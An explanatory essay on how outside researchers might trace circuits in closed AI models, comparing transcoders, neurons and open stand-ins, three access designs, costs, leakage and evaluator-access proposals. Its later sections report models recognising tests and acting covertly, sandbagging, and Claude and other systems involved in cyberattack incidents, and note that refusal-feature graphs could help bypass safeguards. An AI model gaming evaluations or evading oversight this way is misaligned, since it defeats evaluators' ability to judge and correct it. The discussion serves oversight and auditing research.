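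*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons and transcoders on more equal terms. On Gemma 3 4B, it keeps only the most active neurons in each layer. Without training, these neurons did worse than transcoders, as in 2025. With a trained linear correction to the MLP's output, they kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although they still reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on predictions. For a closed model, training this correction would again require some of the recordings, as well as a backward pass through the model.

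With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than graphs made with TopK transcoders, which fix the number of active features.

Many transcoder features are also near copies of neurons. In the 13 public transcoders the paper examines, such features account for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. The features that don't resemble neurons are less stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, the two shared about 22,000 features. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately.

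Neurons are a weaker substitute for transcoder features when the concept is narrow. The researchers looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in its strongest example, while the best neuron almost never was. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron met this test for 20.1% of the phrases. Near copies of neurons were much rarer in early layers, so a neuron graph of a closed model would probably describe the later steps of a computation better than the early ones.

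### Tracing an open model instead

An outsider can trace an open model and assume that a closed one works the same way. This needs no access to the closed model's internals, but the resulting graph describes only the open model. The assumption is sometimes reasonable, since Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to find the capital of Texas through similar steps. But researchers know about that resemblance only because Anthropic traced Haiku.

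*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model can stand in for another, comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all from earlier generations than the current flagships.

Most of the tests used BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A model's answer to the prompt $x$ can be expressed as one number, the log-odds:

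$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

To measure how much the answer depends on sentence $i$, the researchers deleted the sentence and calculated the change:

$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

Both calculations require only output probabilities, so they work on closed models. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the effects of their deletions. For pairs of open models, Chlenski and colleagues also calculated mechanistic fidelity, which compares internal signals such as attention. Cross-level fidelity measures how well one model's internal signals predict the effects of deletions in the other. The table gives the median over pairs of models:

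| Comparison | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence (open models) | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion (open models) | 0.843 |
| How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" (open models) | 0.201 |
| One model's average attention against the other's deletion effects | 0.002 |

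Models that give similar answers can therefore depend on different parts of the passage, and similar internals can mislead too. Open models distributed their attention over the sentences in nearly the same way, but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would change another model's answer.

The contrast between predictions and attributions is weaker than it appears from the first two rows. Two models' log-odds correlate partly because both distinguish the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, and among the "no" questions they were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models answered correctly, they agreed more on attributions than on predictions. But even within these groups, one model's attributions explained only about half of the variation in the other's.

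A stand-in can be much better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence in the passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the one-third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support to the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and counting shared words 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Choosing prompts on which Qwen was confident of its answer didn't help.

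Even if exactly the same deletions changed both models' answers, the models might not share a circuit. Suppose one model infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, while another has memorised the sentence. Deleting "Dallas" would spoil the answer in both. Chlenski and colleagues note that deletion tests suit claims about which inputs matter but may not suit claims about circuits. Disagreement is more informative, because if two models depend on different sentences, a graph of one is unlikely to describe the other.

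Outsiders can't run even this test on many closed models. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't return log probabilities. A researcher could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but the estimates would be poor when one answer is rare. A graph of an open model can still suggest a hypothesis about a closed one, but testing whether the closed model uses the same intermediate steps requires access to its activations.

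### What each version requires

Using a different dictionary mainly changes the bulk recordings and the form of the interventions. Every version that explains the closed model itself still requires reading activations from the prompt, freezing the nonlinear parts and obtaining a linear map from earlier units to later ones, usually with a backward pass.

| Requirement from the closed model | CLT | PLTs | Raw neurons | Open model as stand-in |
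|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk recordings | MLP inputs and outputs at every layer, for the same tokens | MLP inputs and outputs at every layer, on different text if necessary | Neuron activations, for labelling only | None |
| Reading on the prompt | MLP inputs and outputs | MLP inputs and outputs | Neuron activations | None |
| Freezing | Attention patterns and denominators | Attention patterns and denominators | Attention patterns, denominators and the factor $s_i$ in each neuron | None |
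| Linear map through the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with halved gradients at the neurons | None |
| Writing, to test the graph | Usually several MLP outputs per feature | One MLP output per feature | Individual neurons | None |
| Main weakness | Can skip steps | Longer paths and more influence from error terms | Many units with unclear meanings, and less exact edges | Explains a different model |

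## Three interface designs and whether each supports the full procedure

The owner of a closed model and an outside researcher could divide the work of circuit tracing in three ways:

- In design A, the owner returns raw activations and gradients, and the researcher does the rest on other machines.
- In design B, the owner runs the researcher's code beside the model and returns selected results.
- In design C, the owner trains the transcoder and returns finished graphs, together with a tool for interventions.

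Services for open-weight models already work in roughly these ways, so there is some evidence of how each design performs.

### Design A: raw activations and gradients

Training the transcoder is the hardest stage for design A because all the recordings have to leave the owner's machines. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, the recordings total about 240 terabytes, which would take about 22 days to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The next two stages involve sending only about 15 megabytes for a 64-token prompt. The attention patterns can stay with the owner, as long as the owner's software keeps the run in memory and applies the stop-gradients there.

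The edges are more demanding because the gradients for one graph can take up to 60 gigabytes, which would take eight minutes to arrive over the same connection. Computing the whole graph takes less time than that when the model is on the researcher's own machine. The researcher also has to request the batches of targets one after another.

Design A has to accept vectors from the researcher, both as starting points for backward passes and as new values for MLP outputs, because an interface that only returned numbers would leave the graph untested. Constrained patching then takes a single request, since the researcher can calculate all the changed outputs beforehand. Iterative patching is slower because the transcoder is on the researcher's machine and has to re-encode the altered residual stream after every layer. A test over ten layers therefore takes about ten exchanges.

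Petals, a system that spreads the layers of an open model over many volunteers' computers, has the same problem. To change an activation, the user's machine must receive it, alter it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared Petals with their own service, which makes such changes on the server. Over a network carrying about 60 megabytes per second, the two ran a model normally at about the same speed, but Petals was much slower when the experiment replaced activations. Petals also gives users only the residual stream between layers, which isn't enough to train a transcoder.

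Design A supports all five stages if it has the right recording points and write access. It also gives the researcher the most control, because they can keep the transcoder private and calculate the error terms and edges themselves.

### Design B: the researcher's code beside the model

The service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared with Petals is a working example of design B. It combines NNsight, a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, with NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric), which runs those experiments on large models. They built it because downloadable weights aren't much use to people who lack the hardware to run them. Of the interpretability papers they surveyed from since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much stronger open models were available.

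In one of their examples, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last token. This makes the model invert its answer and produce, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth".

1. The researcher writes ordinary-looking code inside a marked block. Python doesn't carry out the instructions when it reaches them. NNsight records each one as a node in a graph of operations, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the intervention graph.
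2. Two kinds of edges connect this graph to the model's own computation. A getter takes a value out of the model, and a setter puts a value back in. Here a setter overwrites the three neurons.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph into a form that it can send over a network and passes it to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the points where the getters and setters attach.
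5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`, in this case the model's output.

The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run. This doesn't prevent circuit tracing, because constrained patching uses values from an earlier run and iterative patching moves forward through the layers.

NNsight exposes the gradients at each part of the model, as well as the inputs and outputs, and lets users change how gradients flow. Users can therefore apply the stop-gradients that the frozen backward pass needs.

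For circuit tracing, the researcher's code could do almost everything on the owner's machines. It would record the prompt, compute the error terms, run the backward passes, choose the next targets and prune the result. Pruning would typically leave around 140,000 of the 69 million edges in a 64-token graph for Gemma 2 2B, which fit in a megabyte or two. Both kinds of patching take one request, because the transcoder and the model are in the same place.

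Training the transcoder is again the difficult stage. NNsight experiments can include training loops, so in principle the recordings never have to leave the owner's servers. But a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with two million features has about 67 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 134 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training needs extra memory beyond the parameters. The owner would have to set aside a group of chips for each researcher's training run, whereas NDIF keeps costs down by having many people share one copy of a model.

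NDIF allows only approved operations and blocks direct access to the weights so that users sharing a model can't disturb each other's experiments. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon runs any code the researcher writes, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. The owner of a closed model can therefore build design B for its own staff, who need less supervision than outsiders.

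Working remotely seems to add little delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same activation-patching experiment on open models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, and NDIF was faster than the computing node they used for comparison on models with 3 billion parameters or more.

NDIF hosts only open models and lets researchers save any activation. The owner of a closed model would want a second approved list, specifying which results researchers may save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

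### Circuit tracing with NNsight

The circuit-tracer library is a direct test of whether someone can write the whole attribution procedure in NNsight. It has two backends, the software layers that give it access to a model's internals. The default is TransformerLens, which supports only models that somebody has added to it. Hanna and colleagues released the NNsight backend on 8 January 2026. It can work with almost any open language model once the researcher specifies where the relevant parts are. The release also added tests to check that the two backends give identical results, including for interventions.

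By default, the library leaves a transcoder's decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed, which is why Hanna and colleagues can recommend just 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. The NNsight backend needs more time and memory than the TransformerLens backend. Unlike TransformerLens, it doesn't let the library move idle parts of the model off the GPU during attribution, and interventions were also slower at first. An update in February 2026 switched to a newer version of NNsight that should run faster, but in the documentation for version 0.5.0 that April, Hanna and colleagues still described the backend as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

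Tracing through NDIF doesn't appear to have happened. In November 2025 Hanna and colleagues expected to connect circuit-tracer's NNsight backend to NDIF "in the near future", but they had not announced the connection in any release up to version 0.5.0. The documentation for that version lists three ways to use circuit-tracer: the Neuronpedia website, a Python script or notebook, and the command line. One difficulty may be that circuit-tracer is designed to run with the whole model on one GPU, while NDIF divides its largest models among many.

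NNsight can express the procedure and NDIF can run NNsight experiments with gradients, but nobody has publicly combined them in a finished tool. NDIF is also available only to people in the United States, according to *Remote Execution*, the documentation for lmprobe, a library that uses NDIF.

### Design C: finished graphs and an intervention tool

The Neuronpedia website has offered something close to design C since 2025. A visitor types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later, without handling a transcoder or writing code. The service began with Gemma 2 2B, and visitors had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June, as Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Programs can also request graphs. Neuronpedia limits each account's requests and raises the limit for approved researchers at no charge. A closed model's owner could use a similar arrangement to control access.

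In August 2025, Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B, with prompts of at most 64 tokens and no interventions at first. It also added interventions for Gemma 2 2B, as Lin (2025) described in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Visitors select a feature or a group of features in the graph, set a strength and see how the model continues the prompt. On the Dallas example, suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Visitors can also add features that were not in the graph, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento".

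The service launched with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, so changing one feature changes one MLP output. An owner who chose a CLT for design C would need to add a setting for individual layers. Without it, researchers would struggle to find skipped steps.

Neuronpedia also displays the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published. They provide part of design C for a closed model. Outsiders can explore them but can't request a graph for their own prompt or change anything in the model. Anyone can upload graphs to Neuronpedia in a standard format, so a company could publish more graphs without connecting its model to an outside service.

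| Stage | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the transcoder | Researcher trains it on exported recordings | Researcher's code trains it on the owner's chips | Owner trains it |
| 2. Run the prompt | Owner returns MLP inputs and outputs | Researcher's code records them beside the model | Owner's software records them |
| 3. Build the local replacement model | Researcher computes error terms, owner applies stop-gradients | Researcher's code does both | Owner's software does both |
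| 4. Compute and prune the graph | Owner returns gradients, researcher turns them into edges | Researcher's code returns a pruned graph | Owner returns a pruned graph |
| 5. Test by intervention | Researcher sends new values for MLP outputs | Any test that the approved operations can express | Only the tests that the tool offers |
| Main drawback | Very large transfers | Owner has to run outsiders' code safely | Researcher can't change the dictionary or the method |

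### Could a closed model support everything?

All three designs can cover the five stages on paper. Whether the owner of a closed model could really provide one of them depends on four premises:

1. The owner's machines can perform every operation in the procedure.
2. The owner can restrict which results leave those machines without spoiling the graph.
3. The cost is bearable.
4. Outsiders can trust what they receive.

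Someone who accepts all four should conclude that circuit tracing doesn't require the release of a model's weights.

### Premise 1: performing every operation

This premise is the easiest to accept because the owner has the weights and Anthropic has carried out all five stages on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Model size doesn't seem to be an obstacle for the basic operations. NDIF can split Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs and, according to the NNsight and NDIF project page, it runs an intervention on every part and then gathers the results.

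A sceptic could reply that the operations the procedure requires can change. Kamath and colleagues needed attention scores for pairs of features to explain why a model attends to one position rather than another, and no interface built around the original March 2025 method would have supplied those scores. Even if a model's owner had implemented that method perfectly, the interface would have been out of date within months.

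That would not be a fair objection to design B, where a new method is mostly new code. It does count against design C, because outsiders would have to wait for the owner to implement each improvement. Design A falls in between, because a researcher who can start a backward pass anywhere and write to any layer can invent many new tests, but none that require a value the interface doesn't expose. So the premise is true of the published procedure in all three designs, but is likely to stay true only in B.

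### Premise 2: restricting the results

The graph contains far less information than the calculation behind it. Each edge is one number, but computing it involves two vectors with thousands of entries. Designs B and C can keep all those vectors on the owner's machines.

The owner could also round the edge values. In the worked example with four sources, the edges 0.225, 0.15, 1.125 and 0.09 sum to 1.59. Rounding them to two significant digits changes the sum to 1.57 and keeps the sources in the same order, and the researcher can still check the sum against the target's preactivation. A large collection of graphs might still reveal something about the weights, which is a reason to limit how many graphs each researcher can request.

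It would be harmful if the owner left out the individual error terms, or the features just below their thresholds, because the graphs would then look cleaner than they should.

The case is harder when the company has a good reason to hide particular features. Suppose a graph includes a feature for a step in making a pathogen, and the company doesn't want to show the passages that activate it. Deleting the feature's node would mislead readers in the same way as deleting error terms. Auditors are especially likely to be interested in prompts whose graphs include such features.

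The owner can avoid this by hiding the feature's label but keeping its node in the graph. An auditor would then see that an unnamed feature at layer 20 supplies, say, 40% of the input to a refusal, and could ask to examine it or test what happens without it. If the owner does this and the graph also includes error terms and near-threshold features, the premise seems right.

### Premise 3: bearing the cost

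A company would need a separate deployment of its model for circuit tracing, rather than simply adding tracing to the systems that answer customers. Those systems use fused code, which combines several operations into one step so that the values in between never reach main memory. They also often use quantized numbers, and answering customers doesn't require backward passes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that widely used serving software such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM lets users query a model but not inspect or modify it.

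For a large model, this needs a lot of hardware. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about one terabyte of GPU memory, or at least 13 H100s, and those chips may sit idle much of the time between researchers' requests. But many researchers can share a single copy, as they do at NDIF, and the company could load it only at set hours. Each 64-token graph requires little computation. The company also has software from training that can run the model backwards, although somebody has to add the stop-gradients and the access points.

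The transcoder is a bigger expense, because the owner needs a new one for each model. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per vector. A CLT with 30 million features, the size of Haiku's largest, would have about 15 trillion parameters. Using the same method as Anthropic's published estimates, training it on 16 billion tokens would take 1,000 H100s about a month. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would take a little over a day. Software that skips inactive features would reduce the CLT's training time considerably, but a company that releases several models a year would still have good reason to choose per-layer transcoders.

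NDIF can serve a model about 15 times the size of Gemma 3 27B, the largest model with per-layer transcoders listed in circuit-tracer's documentation. The largest listed model with a CLT is GPT-OSS 20B. For open models, then, the supply of transcoders seems to limit circuit tracing more than remote access to internals does.

Using the model's own neurons would avoid the training, and support for this has grown. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Goodfire, found neurons to be sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In the same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons in open-weight models on safety tasks. Neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, and detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less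 well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both results make a new dictionary for every model look less necessary, though neither settles whether neurons give good graphs of a frontier model.

Staff time may be harder to find than chips, because Anthropic, which developed circuit tracing, has moved its interpretability research towards other goals. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Circuit tracing is a clear example of that programme. Over the year before the update, the team had turned to work that it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what a model is thinking at different levels of abstraction.

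One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to monitor them by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that Claude and other systems have behaved badly in incidents that include cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

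It isn't clear from the team's recent publications whether it still trains transcoders for new Claude models. Work on sparse dictionaries continued at least until June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project from the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. But the tools the team has featured most recently work differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They built these autoencoders for three Claude models and used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, using backward passes but no dictionary.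 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar turn from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Such a change needn't end work on dictionaries. Google DeepMind released its transcoders for Gemma 3 the same year.

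The new priorities could make parts of the interface easier to build. Lindsey wants to see more monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly, and a company that builds this for its deployed models will have solved some of the problems of reading activations at scale, though it would still lack the frozen backward pass and the transcoder. On balance, the work looks manageable for a frontier company, at least with per-layer transcoders or neurons. But it is doubtful whether a company would assign people to build and maintain the interface when its own researchers are relying more on other methods.

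### Premise 4: trusting the results

An outsider sees only what the owner's machines send back. The graph might describe a slightly different version of the model from the one customers use, or the owner's software might contain a bug. The circuit-tracer library had wrong error terms for some models until January 2026, even though its code was public. Outsiders couldn't check a private service's code for such errors.

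Several checks would catch honest mistakes. Researchers could add up the edges and test the graph by intervention. They could also ask the owner to run the same software on an open model such as Gemma 2 2B, then trace the same prompts on that model themselves and compare the graphs. Finally, they could send identical prompts to the research and commercial interfaces. Rounding would cause some differences, but frequent disagreement over the first few tokens would suggest that the interfaces run different models.

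None of this would stop a determined owner from cheating. A company could connect the research interface to a version of the model trained to look better, and the graphs would pass every check because they would be accurate for that version. Comparing replies would help only if the two versions answered the test prompts differently. To rule this out, someone both sides trust would have to inspect the deployment on the owner's premises and confirm which weights it uses.

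The designs differ in how much room they leave for error and deceit. In design A, the researcher trains the transcoder and calculates the edges, so to deceive the researcher, the owner would have to falsify the activations consistently over billions of tokens. In design B, the researcher chooses the code but relies on the owner to run it unaltered. Design C requires the most trust, because the owner also controls the dictionary and the labels.

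Labels can mislead even when they are produced honestly. An automatic label on Neuronpedia described one Gemma 2 2B feature as responding to citation numbers. Lin then tried a labelling method that also uses the token after each of the feature's strongest activations. That token was always an 8, and the new label was "say 8". An outsider who received only the first label would have misread the feature in every graph that contained it. An owner who chose design C would therefore need to supply the example passages along with the labels.

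## What the interface would give away and what access companies grant

Outsiders have to trust the results that a closed model's owner sends them, and the owner has to trust outsiders with those results, because some of them could help someone copy the model or get around its safeguards.

### How much each output reveals

Raw activations in bulk would probably help someone copy a model the most, followed by gradients, feature activations and pruned graphs. A single reply containing one token's residual stream vector from every layer would reveal the vector's length and the number of layers, so limiting the number of requests wouldn't protect these details of the architecture. Owners of open models publish these dimensions, so they aren't dangerous in themselves, but they would help competitors estimate a closed model's size and running costs.

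A large set of activations could also be used to train a copy of the model. Anyone with the inputs and outputs recorded for a transcoder could use them to train an ordinary MLP instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the MLPs hold about four-fifths of the weights in each layer. Someone copying a model from its replies has only its final output to train on, whereas these recordings include the correct output for every layer. The owner couldn't tell from the requests whether someone was doing honest research or copying the model, because both would require the same data.

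Gradients reveal information about products of the model's weights. A frozen backward pass takes a vector the researcher chooses and returns it multiplied by the OV matrices along the way. One pass mixes the contributions of many heads, but thousands of passes with different starting vectors reveal far more.

Stop-gradients limit what leaks because the gradient then runs through the OV matrices, which hold only a small share of the parameters, instead of through the whole model. An owner who offered only frozen passes would therefore give away less without making circuit tracing any harder.

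Feature activations reveal more to a researcher who has the transcoder's decoder vectors, because the vectors can be used to turn the activations back into approximate MLP outputs. Without them, the activations are numbers attached to unlabeled units. A finished transcoder is also a rough copy of the MLPs, so a model owner who trains one has a reason to keep its vectors private.

In a pruned graph, each edge combines every route between two features into one number. Where no attention head lies between the features, that number comes mostly from the transcoder's vectors and reveals little about the model's weights. Exact layer numbers on the nodes would still reveal roughly how many layers the model has, but the owner could give each node's approximate depth instead.

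This ranking doesn't hold for misuse. A pruned graph of a refusal reveals little about the weights to a competitor, but it can show which features made the model refuse. That could be more useful to someone trying to get around the model's safeguards than terabytes of uninterpreted activations.

Ordinary interfaces leak information too. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a production language model from its outputs. According to Charnock and colleagues, this work shows that log probabilities can reveal the length of a model's internal vectors and that an embedding layer is at risk. Several newer models return fewer log probabilities than their predecessors did, but it isn't clear whether this risk is the reason. Charnock and colleagues also cite research from 2018 and 2021 as evidence that activations and gradients could help evaluators recover a model's internal parameters,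 or even its weights.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to look inside a model and need information about how its developer built it. According to the summary of this argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), auditors who only send prompts can try a limited number of them, their choice of prompts reflects their own assumptions, and their explanations can misidentify what caused an output.

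In 2023, Bucknall and Trager asked what researchers would need from an interface that kept the weights on the company's servers. Their categories included sampling from the model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found it largely unclear which functions would help researchers most. Inspection and modification correspond to the reading and writing that circuit tracing requires, but an engineer could not learn from such broad categories that a researcher must also be able to hold the normalization denominators constant.

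A newer argument for deeper access is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would pass but might still behave badly in use.

Apollo Research had studied this with OpenAI by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning this way, so outsiders needed special access even for this experiment.

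Editing the reasoning doesn't help when a model recognises a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases and signs in the activations alone in 6.5%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in two models and found that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

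On this basis, Apollo Research asks companies to give evaluators three things that bear on circuit tracing:

- activations, by default, whenever evaluators can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)
- steering, where the company itself uses it to make a model less aware of tests
- parity, meaning that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it

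These experiments strongly support giving researchers access to read and change activations, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of what circuit tracing needs, because none of them used an attribution graph. A company could let researchers read and change activations without building a frozen backward pass or recording enough text to train a transcoder.

### The case for graded access

Charnock and colleagues would match the depth of access to the risk a model poses. They propose three levels:

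- Level 1 gives evaluators the model's outputs and written reasoning, along with versions that have fewer safety measures. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log probabilities and the responses of safety filters. It suits significant jumps in capability.
- Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, including the ability to change internal states. It suits step changes in capability, or cases where a decision to release the model depends on the results.

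Circuit tracing requires Level 3 access. Charnock and colleagues include activations in their broader grey-box category but not in Level 2, so a company could grant Level 2 access without supporting even the first stage of the method.

Companies worry about theft, but also that an evaluator could misuse a model with fewer safeguards, leak weaknesses in the safety filters, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time that the company may need elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that companies can probably manage these problems, and they consider Level 2 clearly feasible today.

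Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to map the risks in more detail. With support from Google, they held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier laboratories. They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk, and the table gives some of the results.

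| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The categories are also too broad to show how risky circuit tracing would be. "Reading its internals" includes reading the weights, and the rating for theft is high mainly because someone could take the weights directly. A researcher can trace circuits without seeing the weights.

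"Changing its internals" likewise covers both permanent changes to the weights and temporary changes to activations. An intervention on a graph lasts only for that run, so the next user gets an unaltered model. The high rating for bypassing safeguards still applies, because a researcher who can suppress refusal features might get answers that the model would normally withhold. Most circuit-tracing tests need only next-token probabilities, so the owner could limit how much text the model writes after an intervention.

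Apollo Research and Charnock et al. both think outsiders can examine a model's internals safely under the right conditions, but they disagree mainly about when to allow it. Apollo Research would provide activations whenever there are grounds to suspect that a model is gaming its tests. Charnock et al. would reserve them for unusually large advances in capability or for a time when better privacy tools exist. If newer models hide their awareness of tests as often as Apollo Research fears, a rule based on such advances could withhold activations when evaluators need them most.

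### Which needs the proposals name

| What circuit tracing needs | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Level 3 | Selected activations at Level 2, all at Level 3 | By default, where evaluators suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging |
| Recording a very large body of text | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Holding attention patterns and denominators fixed | Not named | Not named | Not named |
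| Backward passes | Gradients at Level 3 | Gradients at Level 3 | Only in describing the EU's terms for companies' own evaluators |
| Changing activations | Level 3 | Level 3 | Only steering that the company already uses |

Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. Their Level 2 includes some activations, and their Level 3 includes the weights. Two companies could both promise Level 2 and offer different things. A researcher planning to trace circuits would do better to request the specific operations they need than to request a level.

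The levels are also meant to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. Charnock and colleagues regard Level 1 as the minimum under the code and Level 3 as beyond current practice. According to Apollo Research, the code is more specific about companies' own evaluators, for whom adequate access includes activations, gradients and logits where appropriate.

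Parity between inside and outside evaluators could in principle give outsiders everything in the table, because they would be entitled to equivalent access if a company's own evaluators used attribution graphs. But Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards other tools, so parity with its staff might give outsiders written descriptions of activations but no circuit tracing.

None of the proposals deals with the time needed to prepare a transcoder. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues' Level 3 would allow more. Training a CLT for a large model could take that long by itself. Evaluators often get less time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unless the transcoder is ready before the evaluation starts, access to activations and gradients wouldn't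 be enough for circuit tracing.

### What companies grant today

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Companies had offered some shallower kinds of access. OpenAI had provided fine-tuning and log probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as the filters' scores. In May, Apollo Research was still asking for access to activations, although it says it works with all the frontier laboratories on pre-release tests.

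Companies have given outsiders deeper access in other ways, much of it to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw written reasoning. In separate three-week exercises that METR announced in March and October, outsiders looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Evaluators learn much more from this work about how companies use and supervise their models, but reading a model's reasoning or testing its monitors doesn't require access to its activations.

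An arrangement at Anthropic has come closest to letting outsiders work as insiders. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does, and compared some of the information involved, such as details of computing and training, to commercial secrets that it couldn't publish.

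EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, adds that their access to internal tools is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

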